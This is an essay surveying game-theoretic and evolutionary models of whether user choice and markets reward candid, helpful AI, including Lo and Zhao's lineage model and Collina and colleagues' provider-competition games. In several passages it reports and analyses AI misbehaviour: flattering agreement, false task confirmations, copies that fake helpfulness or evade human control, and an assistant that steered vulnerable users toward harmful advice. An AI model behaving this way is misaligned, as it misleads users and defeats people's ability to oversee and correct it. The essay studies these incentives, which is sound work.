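Developers can override users' choices more easily for the worse than for the better. People who chose an assistant for its candor have no say in the next version, which usually has the same name, and they can leave only if they notice the change. The provider may even gain at first if the new answers please people more. Over a year or two, an assistant's candor probably depends more on what developers decide to measure, and when they decide to ignore the measurements, than on users switching assistants. Switching limits how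 unpopular an assistant can become, but it does much less to limit how misleading a well-liked one can become.

OpenAI has since returned part of the decision to users by letting them choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This lets the company keep people who want warmth without giving everyone the same flattering default. But people losing touch with reality may be the least likely to choose the candid personality.

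## A model of when human support favors helpful AI

Price's equation can account for a change in candor after it happens, but it can't predict which kind of AI will spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a November 2026 draft by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, tries to do that. It starts from the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 conjecture that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao find that dependence isn't enough. People also have to be fairly accurate in directing their support to the AI systems that help them.

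### The setup

The model follows lineages of AI, which are sets of copies that share a way of behaving, such as one company's model family. Time is measured in generations, each a cycle of training and deployment that lasts about three months to a year.

A self-directed copy uses all its resources to replicate and leaves *m* copies in the next generation. A helping copy, which Lo and Zhao call aligned, uses a share *c* of its resources to serve people and leaves only *m*(1 − *c*). Behavior that leaves more copies becomes more common, whether or not the copies intend it.

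With probability *p*, a failure hits the whole lineage at once in a given generation, such as a flaw in the shared model, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Without human help, the lineage can then restore *h*ₐ copies for each copy, and people add another *h*ₕ for each copy they choose to support. In normal generations, people can reward the copies they choose with extra resources, worth a fraction *B* of *m*.

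People support a helping copy with probability *s*, called targeting accuracy, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. At *s* = 1 people support every helping copy and no self-directed ones, and at *s* = ½ they support both kinds equally often. The difference between the two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1, so an accuracy of 0.9 gives an *r* of 0.8.

| Average copies left by | Normal generation | Generation with a failure |
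|---|---|---|
| A helping copy | *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) | *sh*ₕ + *h*ₐ |
| A self-directed copy | *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) | (1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ |

### Rewards that cover the cost

In a normal generation, a helping copy gives up *c* and receives *rB* more in rewards than a self-directed one. After a failure, it also gets *rh*ₕ more in restoration. If *rB* is at least *c*, helping is never worse and sometimes better, so selection favors lineages whose copies all help.

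Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Under this rule, selection favors helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Relatedness matters because it measures how likely the relative is to carry the same genes. In the AI model, *r* measures how much more likely support is to go to a copy that helps.

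Suppose helping uses 40% of a copy's resources (*c* = 0.4) and people are right 90% of the time. A reward of *B* = 0.5 is then enough, since both kinds of copy leave 1.05*m* in a normal generation and the helping copy does better after a failure. If accuracy falls to 70%, the reward has to be twice as large, and at 55%, eight times as large.

At an accuracy of ½, no reward is large enough for helping to spread, however much people gain from being helped. If one lineage makes its users richer and they spend the extra money on AI of every kind, every lineage gains equally. Only the helpful lineage used resources to help, so it falls behind. Helping spreads only if the return goes disproportionately to the lineages that help.

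### Helping as insurance

Selection can favor some helping even when the rewards are less than what a copy gives up to help, because the copies in a lineage can all fail at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a simpler case. An environment rewards one action in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, and copies that choose the wrong action leave no descendants. A single copy does best by always taking the first action, but if every copy did so, the lineage would die out the first time the environment rewarded the second. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies take the first action and 20% take the second, even though a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average.

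Something similar happens with restoration. In one example, a failure occurs in one generation out of ten (*p* = 0.1), with *c* = 0.4, *s* = 0.9, *m* = 1.5 and *h*ₕ = 1. There are no rewards in normal times, and the lineage cannot restore itself.

| Share of copies that help | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
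| None | 1.50 | 0.10 | +14% |
| 13.75% | 1.42 | 0.21 | +17% |
| All | 0.90 | 0.90 | −10% |

The mixed lineage ends a normal generation with 5.5% fewer copies than the self-directed one, but it has about twice as many left after a failure. Because growth compounds, that doubling makes up for the shortfall from several normal generations.

To find the best share *f* when *B* = 0, Lo and Zhao maximize the average logarithm of the growth factor,

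*p* · log[(1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ + *f* · *rh*ₕ] + (1 − *p*) · log[*m*(1 − *fc*)].

Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 as 1.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of helping as insurance, which rises as failures become more frequent and falls as the burden of helping grows. It also limits the share of copies that help. In the example it is 0.25, so even perfect judges would get help from only a quarter of the copies. The middle term, which Lo and Zhao call leakage, accounts for the support that self-directed copies receive by mistake, which gives them some of the insurance without helping. The last term, substitution, is the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable.

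In the example, leakage lowers the share by 0.9 · 0.1/0.8 = 0.1125, to 0.1375. If the lineage can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, substitution lowers the share by another 0.1125, to 0.025.

Helping disappears altogether if accuracy is no higher than

[(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*],

which is about 0.82 in the example with *h*ₐ = 0. People who judge correctly four times out of five would get no help at all. If failures came once in 100 generations instead of once in ten, the threshold would be almost 0.98.

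Even modest rewards work much better than restoration alone. The general formula replaces *p*/*c* with *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*)/(*c* − *rB*), which gives these results in the example.

| Reward *B* | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.4 or more | 100% |

So all copies help somewhat once the reward reaches about 0.38, because rewards and insurance together are then enough. The reward alone does not cover the whole cost until it reaches 0.5.

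A mixed lineage is possible only if its copies can act differently. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage whose copies all do the same thing in each generation. It can't hedge, so selection favors either full helping or none. Without rewards, accuracy in the example would have to reach about 0.99 before selection favored helping. Assistants probably fall between these cases, since copies of one model handle different conversations but tend to make the same mistakes.

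AI autonomy weakens all of this insurance. At an accuracy of 0.9, the example lineage stops helping once its own ability to recover reaches about 12% of what people offer. With perfect accuracy, it stops at about 28%. If a lineage can gain autonomy by investing resources, selection switches abruptly from helping to investing when a unit of resources restores more copies if invested than if used to help. The balance can also change without new technology, because a growing AI population has to share a limited amount of human repair work. These results quantify Hendrycks's warning that reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer. Rewards are less vulnerable, since *rB* ≥ *c* favors full helping whatever the lineage can restore by itself, but *B* would also shrink if AI systems no longer needed people's money.

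### Why people may stop checking

So far, accuracy has been fixed, but finding out which AI systems help takes time and effort. Lo and Zhao therefore let people differ in whether they check. Those who check support the right copies with accuracy *s*ₜ, while the rest are right half the time. If a fraction *σ* of people check, the average accuracy is *σs*ₜ + (1 − *σ*)/2.

In the example without rewards, checkers with an accuracy of 0.9 would have to make up more than about 80% of the population before any copies helped. Even if checkers never made a mistake, they would have to make up about 64%.

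The people who don't check still enjoy the helpful AI that the checkers' efforts bring about. Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying for it, as they can from clean air. Lo and Zhao write the advantage of checkers over everyone else as, in slightly simplified notation,

*κ* · *b* · *f* − *c*ₜ,

where *b* is what a person would gain if all copies helped, *f* is the share that do, *c*ₜ is the cost of checking, and *κ* is the part of the gain that only checkers receive. If *κ* is zero, checkers pay the cost and gain nothing extra, so their share of the population falls until no copies help.

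Checking may die out even when *κ* is positive, because its benefit depends on how many other people check. Lo and Zhao measure costs and benefits in population growth, but this example uses dollars for simplicity. Suppose that if every copy helped, someone who checks would gain $10 a month more than someone who doesn't (*κb* = 10), and that checking costs $1 a month. If everyone checks, 13.75% of copies help, so checking is worth about $1.38 a month and people keep doing it. If 90% check, only 7.5% of copies help, so checking is worth 75 cents and more people stop. Checking spreads to everyone if more than about 94% of people check, and dies out if fewer do.

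Lo and Zhao prove these results only for the case without rewards. Setting *B* = 0.5 in their general formula lowers the turning point in the same example to about 56%. A market that rewards helpful AI well can therefore favor it despite many more careless customers, though most customers must still be careful.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gets a more encouraging number from a different model, in which users can deal with the same developer for ten rounds. The developer earns 4 a round from every user it keeps. Making the product safe costs it 0.5, while making it unsafe brings a fine of 0.1, so it earns 3.5 a round from each user with a safe product and 3.9 with an unsafe one. But users who check leave an unsafe developer after the first round, so it averages only 0.39 a round from each of them. By this arithmetic, an unsafe product is more profitable only if roughly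 89% or more of users never check.

The required number of checkers is much smaller here because they make no mistakes and take away their business in every remaining round, whereas the insurance in Lo and Zhao's example matters in only one generation out of ten. Another reason is that safety costs the developer 12.5% of its income instead of 40%.

Checking is fragile for the same reason in both models. When nearly all developers are safe, checking finds nothing, so users stop checking and developers can cheat again. In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, a very low cost of checking kept developers safe. When each check cost 0.5, against a benefit of 4 from a safe product, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, developers became unsafe and most users eventually stopped using AI.

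Users can also check less often once a partner has a good record. In the simulations in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a strategy that watched its partner closely at first and only occasionally afterward succeeded in a wide range of social interactions. It also did well against a strategy that built up trust in order to exploit it. Alternatively, users can leave the checking to a regulator. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users decide whether to trust AI based on how well regulators do their job, and this can sustain safe development. Users still have to judge the regulator, but they don't have to judge each product.

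### Users who switch on principle

The boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract looks like the kind of choice that Lo and Zhao describe, because people gave up a familiar assistant to support a company whose conduct they preferred. If their departure had forced OpenAI to change the contract, everyone who cared about surveillance would have gained, including people who kept using ChatGPT. For a person who switches only for this reason, *κ* is close to zero. One subscriber among tens of millions also makes almost no difference to the outcome, so anyone who weighs only the consequences has little reason to switch.

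Many people made the effort anyway. Checking was unusually easy that weekend because news outlets widely reported what each company had done. Switching also had private rewards, which would be part of *κ* in the model, such as a clear conscience and the approval of friends who saw the screenshot of the canceled subscription. A boycott is public, unlike most conversations with an assistant, so it can earn a person a reputation for having principles.

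Under the model, this kind of switching should fade once the news does, unless people find something in the new assistant that they want for themselves. That roughly fits what happened after the boycott, when Claude kept many of its new users, but Anthropic was also releasing tools at the time, which makes the episode a poor test.

The model also differs from the boycott in how behavior changes. In the model, checkers decline because they leave fewer descendants, which would take lifetimes. Users can drop a habit in a week or pick it up from a friend. They have the same incentive to leave the effort to others, but Lo and Zhao's work doesn't address how fast they would respond to it.

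Choosing an honest assistant for your own use is more likely to be worthwhile than boycotting one over a contract. The user gets honest answers immediately, whatever other people do, so *κ* may be quite high. Only the effect on the next model is a public benefit, because a provider that improves its default to win back careful users also improves it for careless ones.

### Reading the model as a market

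Lo and Zhao wrote about AI lineages and the human population, so applying their model to consumer products is an interpretation. In this reading, their reward *B* naturally represents the extra income that a provider earns because people judge its assistant to be helpful, and which it can spend on running more copies and training a successor. The cost *c* is the income that the provider gives up to be trustworthy, for example by using extra computing to check answers or by turning down advertising.

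*B* includes only the extra income a provider earns because its assistant is honest. Income it would earn either way belongs to *m*, so a company's revenue is a poor measure of *B*. In Zou's survey, respondents said they would pay an average of $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, about a third of a $20 subscription. If that money went to providers that kept sponsors out, *B* would be about 0.32. With an accuracy of 0.9, this would cover a cost of up to 26% of income. The survey's choices were hypothetical, so the true figure is probably lower.

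The market reading has an advantage over the original model, in which people who don't check choose which copies to support at random. In a market, they can ask a careful friend which assistant to use, or follow a reviewer, and so raise *s* with almost no effort. This works as long as some people do the checking themselves and the others can tell whom to follow.

Flattery lowers *s* when users mistake an assistant's agreement for help, as many do, because they then reward the wrong lineage. Lo and Zhao assume that people misclassify both kinds of copy equally often, with probability *ε*. An institution that misclassifies 10% of copies, and supports those it classifies as helpful 95% of the time, has an overall accuracy of 0.95 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.86. But equal error rates don't fit flattery, because people often mistake a sycophantic answer for a useful one and seldom do the reverse.

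The formula can be adapted by letting *r* be the chance of supporting a helping copy minus the chance of supporting any other. In the booking example from an earlier section, users approved 90% of false confirmations and 45% of honest reports of failure, so *r* is −0.45. Larger rewards then select more strongly for false confirmations. Lo and Zhao exclude this case by assuming that *s* is at least ½. That may be reasonable for a society trying to judge AI correctly, but it is a strong assumption about customers who judge an answer in the second after reading it. Brennan and colleagues likewise note that, in their own model, an environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as good conduct, depending on which it rewards.

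A harsher penalty for self-directed behavior doesn't always favor helpful AI. Lo and Zhao add a penalty that cuts the replication of any copy that people judge to be self-directed. They also include copies that only look helpful, at a cost *c*ᵈ, and copies that evade human control. In their example, the cost of real helping is 10%, of looking helpful 15%, and of evasion 20%, and people misjudge one copy in ten. Helping wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty leaves selfishness advantageous. A stronger one hurts the helpful copies that people misjudge, but not the copies that only look helpful, because people never detect them.

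All of that depends on fake help taking more effort than real help. If it takes less, no penalty makes real help win. For an assistant, agreeing with the user is usually easier than finding out whether the user is right. So even harsh boycotts and bad reviews can do little to reduce flattery until people or testers get better at recognizing it.

The market also has a rough counterpart to how people restore a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model, since user protests brought back GPT-4o after its sudden removal. But those users were loyal to it at least partly because of its warmth, which is not the same as helpfulness.

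### What the authors concede

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate *p*, and the cost of helping and the accuracy of human judgment are almost as hard to measure. They also define helping by what AI systems do, so the model doesn't cover the goals of a system that might foresee how people will respond and plan around it. The model also leaves out companies, which in practice decide which AI systems to train and release. Lo and Zhao disclose that ChatGPT and Claude supplied derivations for several results, and say they reviewed them.

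To see how much the uncertain numbers matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no rewards and no AI autonomy. Selection favored some helping in 7.9% of the combinations. Only 2.4% of the combinations had enough helping to keep the human population from shrinking as AI becomes abundant, under their assumption that self-directed AI harms people. Adding a reward of *B* = 0.2 raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities, but the increase also suggests that steady rewards have a larger effect than rescue after a failure.

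Selection in the model is also slow. Lo and Zhao mostly assume that AI behavior has already reached the share of helping that selection favors, but their appendix gives a lower limit on the average time a better type takes to catch up. In the example without rewards, a lineage with the best mix that started at a hundredth the size of a purely self-directed one would need at least 198 generations, or about 50 years with a new generation every three months. With a reward of 0.5, a lineage whose copies all help would need at least 21 generations, or a little over five years. In their simulations of what happens when human control ends, a population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to its final share of helping.

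## Models of competition among AI providers

In Lo and Zhao's model, behavior spreads by selection. Providers can also plan ahead, taking into account what users and rivals will do. Game theorists study such competition by looking for Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only its own behavior.

### Providers with opposing biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a user can do well when every provider has its own agenda. The simplest version of their model is a game with four steps.

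1. Each provider commits to an assistant, meaning a fixed rule for what it says at any point in a conversation. This represents training a model and releasing it.
2. The user learns how each assistant behaves and picks the one that will serve her best on average.
3. She talks to it and learns something about a fact she can't observe, such as which treatment suits a patient.
4. She acts, and everyone receives a payoff that depends on her action and the fact.

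Providers care what the user does even if she chose another provider's assistant, much as a drug company loses a sale when a doctor prescribes a rival's drug.

No provider has to share the user's goals, but some mix of the providers' goals has to come close to them. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the fact is *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of provider *i*, all between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues require weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

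|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action and fact. In every equilibrium, the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2*ε*.

A version of their medical example with two providers shows why. Suppose a patient is equally likely to need drug A or drug B, and the doctor scores 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each provider also scores 1 when the patient gets the right drug, but provider A gets 2 more whenever the doctor prescribes drug A, and provider B gets 2 more for drug B. (Dividing by 3 would put the scores between 0 and 1.) The providers' average score is always the doctor's score plus 1, so their biases cancel and *ε* is zero.

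| Assistants on offer | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each recommends its own drug, and the doctor picks A's assistant | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Provider B switches to honest advice, and the doctor picks B's assistant | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Provider B gains 1.5 by becoming honest. The same reasoning rules out every other outcome that is bad for the doctor. The providers' scores add up to 2 plus twice the doctor's score. If either provider gives honest advice, the doctor is always right and scores 1, and each provider scores 2. If the doctor scores less than 1, the providers' total is below 4, so at least one of them scores less than 2 and would gain by becoming honest.

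This works only if the biases conflict. Suppose both providers get the extra 2 points for drug A, perhaps because its maker advertises with both. If both always recommend drug A, each scores 2.5. A provider that switched to honest advice would score 2, so neither switches, and the doctor is right half the time. AI providers may well share some biases of this kind. Many earn more when users talk for longer or buy something, and few have the opposite incentive. One provider without the shared bias would protect the doctor, but only if the doctor could recognize it.

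### How realistic the condition is

Providers' goals might also surround the user's because the providers all try to serve her but err in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers this would take if the errors were independent. With ten possible actions and ten possible facts, their formula shows that 415 providers are needed for the simple average of the providers' goals to be within 0.1 of the user's with 95% confidence. The real market has far fewer large providers, and their errors are probably not independent, since they train on similar data.

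A well-chosen weighting can do much better than a simple average. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, with one prompt standing for the user and 100 rewordings of it standing for the providers. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about half the squared error of the best single one. For movie ratings, where real viewers' average scores stood for the user, the error fell by 75%. In US opinion polls, mixes of nine models' answers came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did. These results show that a good mix often exists, but they measure the average gap between the mix and the user, while the theorem depends on the largest gap. They also don't show that companies would compete as the theory predicts. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user never did worse than the guarantee, and adding a second provider usually helped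 a lot.

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who makes mistakes. She talks to every assistant, honestly reports her current estimates, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(*λ* × its estimated payoff). With *λ* = 20, she is about seven times as likely to choose an option that looks 0.1 better than another, and with two options her mistakes reduce her expected payoff by at most 0.035. However, the guarantee assumes that what she knows and what the assistants know overlap rather than complete each other, and that the conversations run long enough for their estimates to agree. With these numbers, the formula requires more than 10²⁶ rounds of conversation to reduce the remaining error to about 0.13. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but it gives no guarantee for a chat of ordinary length.

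The researchers acknowledge that the user also has to draw correct conclusions from what she hears. In the simplest version, she has to know how well each assistant would serve her before she picks one. This assumption sets *n*, the fraction of users who notice a bad practice, to one in the earlier inequality. The theory therefore fits a hospital that tests several assistants better than it fits a patient who tries them at home.

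### What happens without rivalry

Consulting several biased assistants doesn't help much if each provider ignores the others. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so they exactly meet the condition that the providers' payoffs combine to match the user's.

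A prosecutor who thinks he is the judge's only source always says "guilty", because the judge would convict anyway. A defense lawyer who thinks she is the only source reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. When she says "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be innocent or guilty, and the judge acquits. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer, while full information would give 2. Once the prosecutor takes the defense lawyer into account, he has a reason to tell the truth, since full disclosure would double his average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

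### When assistants treat each user differently

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users and compares assistants that can answer each user differently, such as those with memory, with models that work the same way for everyone, such as openly downloadable ones. It assumes that each provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user, and that some mix of the providers' parts for a given user comes close to that user's goals. Under these assumptions, when providers can personalize, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knows only what all the providers know.

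When providers can't inform users separately, the same condition allows an equilibrium in which no user learns anything. Suppose Ana and Ben each need the answer to a question with 20 equally likely answers. They each get 1 for acting on the right answer, 0.1 for doing nothing and 0 for acting on a wrong answer. One provider gets 1/3 if Ana acts on the right answer and 2/3 if Ben does nothing. The other gets the same payoffs with Ana and Ben swapped. A provider with one public assistant can't tell one of them without telling the other, so it gets 1/3 by revealing the answer and 2/3 by keeping quiet. Both providers keep quiet, and Ana and Ben do nothing and get 0.1 each.

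With personalization, one provider tells Ana and the other tells Ben. Both users get 1, and each provider gets 1/3, less than if neither had spoken. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Thisse and Vives, in which companies that can charge each customer a different price end up in a prisoner's dilemma that drives prices down.

With personalization, existing users also keep the same guarantee when newcomers arrive. In the public game, a provider that wants to keep a new user uninformed may leave everyone uninformed.

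Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which an assistant learned to single out the 2% of users who were vulnerable, suggests the opposite conclusion. In Collina and colleagues' game, each user correctly judges which assistant serves her best, so a provider that deceives her loses her as a user. The vulnerable users in the experiment, however, approved of harmful advice. Personalization gives users more of what they reward, so it benefits them only if they reward behavior that is good for them.

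### Newspapers and readers who like to be right

Economists who study the press have reached a more pessimistic conclusion about competition. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories toward those beliefs. In their hypothetical example, described in a Harvard Magazine article also titled *The Market for News*, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. Two newspapers give the same figures, but one reports growing fears of a recession, while the other writes that the rate "inched up" and predicts a turnaround.

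Competition doesn't remove the slant, as a small calculation shows. Suppose unemployment rose by 0.2 points but readers believe it rose by 0.6. They dislike a report more the further it is from the truth, and the further it is from their belief. If both dislikes grow with the square of the distance and count equally, readers' favorite report is 0.4, halfway between the two. A newspaper that printed 0.2 would lose readers to one that printed 0.4, so every newspaper prints 0.4.

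In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer find that when readers share a belief, competition lowers prices but leaves all newspapers with the same slant. When readers disagree, as they do about politics, newspapers divide the market and slant toward extreme positions, though someone who read all of them could get an unbiased view. They conclude that accuracy depends more on differences among readers than on competition. In *another view of news bias as selling point*, Mullainathan notes that discussion of bias had grown over 20 years in which competition also grew. That fits the theory, although people may have complained more without the news becoming more biased.

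The two theories make different assumptions about what people want from information. In Collina and colleagues' game, the user's payoff depends only on what she does and what is true, so she values an answer only for how much it improves her decisions. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers also enjoy being agreed with. In both theories, competition gives people what they want, so if Collina and colleagues' user also enjoyed agreement, a "perfectly aligned" assistant would presumably flatter her, and competition would push providers to do the same. The earlier experiments on agreement suggest that each theory fits some conversations. People making economic decisions gained nothing from extra agreement, while people describing a quarrel liked being told they were right.

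Personalization would make things worse for users who enjoy agreement. A newspaper has to choose which readers to please, and people can compare it with newspapers that please others. An assistant can agree with each user separately, so someone who consulted five assistants might hear their own opinion from all of them.

"Media Bias and Reputation", a 2006 paper by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, shows that slant can arise even when people want only the truth. People who can't check a source tend to judge its quality by whether it fits what they already believe. Suppose you are 80% sure of something and think an assistant is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or useless, meaning right half the time. If it agrees with you, the chance that it is excellent rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. An excellent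 assistant that knows you are wrong can therefore improve its reputation by agreeing with you. That incentive disappears if you soon learn the truth, because the chance then rises to 67% if the assistant was right and falls to zero if it was wrong.

### Paying someone else to check

Other models use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy strategies that earn more, and let users pay for information about which products are safe. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, developers can make their products safe at a cost of 0.1, and they earn 0.4 whenever someone adopts a product. Users gain 0.4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free news outlet that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay 0.1 for a careful outlet that is right 90% of the time.

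| User's strategy | Average payoff if the product is safe | Average payoff if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Follow the free outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Follow the careful outlet | 0.26 | −0.18 |

With these payoffs, users do best by following the careful outlet only when between about 41% and 82% of developers are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better by avoiding AI, and if more are, they do better by adopting everything. Developers' incentive to be safe depends on how many users follow the careful outlet. These users adopt 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so each of them makes a safe product worth 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32 more to its developer than an unsafe one. Safety is therefore worth its cost of 0.1 only if more than about 31% of users follow the careful outlet.

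The result is a cycle like the one in Bashir and colleagues' model, with safety rising and falling as users start and stop paying for careful news. If too few developers are safe at the start, users may give up on AI before the cycle begins. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% led to only unsafe products and no users. In simulations where users and developers occasionally tried new strategies at random, populations escaped that state. Cooperation broke down when the cost of safety to developers exceeded about 0.25.

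The careful outlet in this model makes random mistakes but has no bias. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues point out that real outlets may be too enthusiastic or too critical, and that bias may be profitable. If users choose their news partly for agreement, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume, outlets will face the same pressure to agree with users as the assistants they cover. A free outlet that says a popular assistant is safe could then attract more readers than a careful one that says it isn't.

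### Trust as a way to save on checking

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) uses evolutionary game theory to study when a player benefits from trusting a partner and checking it less often. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where checking the other player's move lowers a player's payoff, strategies that trust a partner can beat tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so has to check every round. Checking less often probably saves more with AI, because it is harder to find out what an assistant did than what a person did.

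Suppose you deal with a partner for 50 rounds, losing 0.1 points for each check and 1 point for each round in which the partner cheats you. Checking every round loses you 5 points. Checking the first five rounds and then a random one in ten loses you about 1. But if a partner behaves well for five rounds and then cheats, you would catch it after about ten rounds of cheating instead of one. With these numbers, trusting partners after five rounds is better on average if fewer than about three in ten cheat this way.

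Bashir and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't stop checking AI products altogether, because companies could then shift more and more risk onto them. Users can leave the checking to a regulator, but regulators may also cut corners, since enforcing rules takes effort. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, users who trust AI only when its regulators do their job give those regulators a reason to do it, provided enforcement doesn't cost too much. However, users who misjudge the regulator will misjudge every product it approves.
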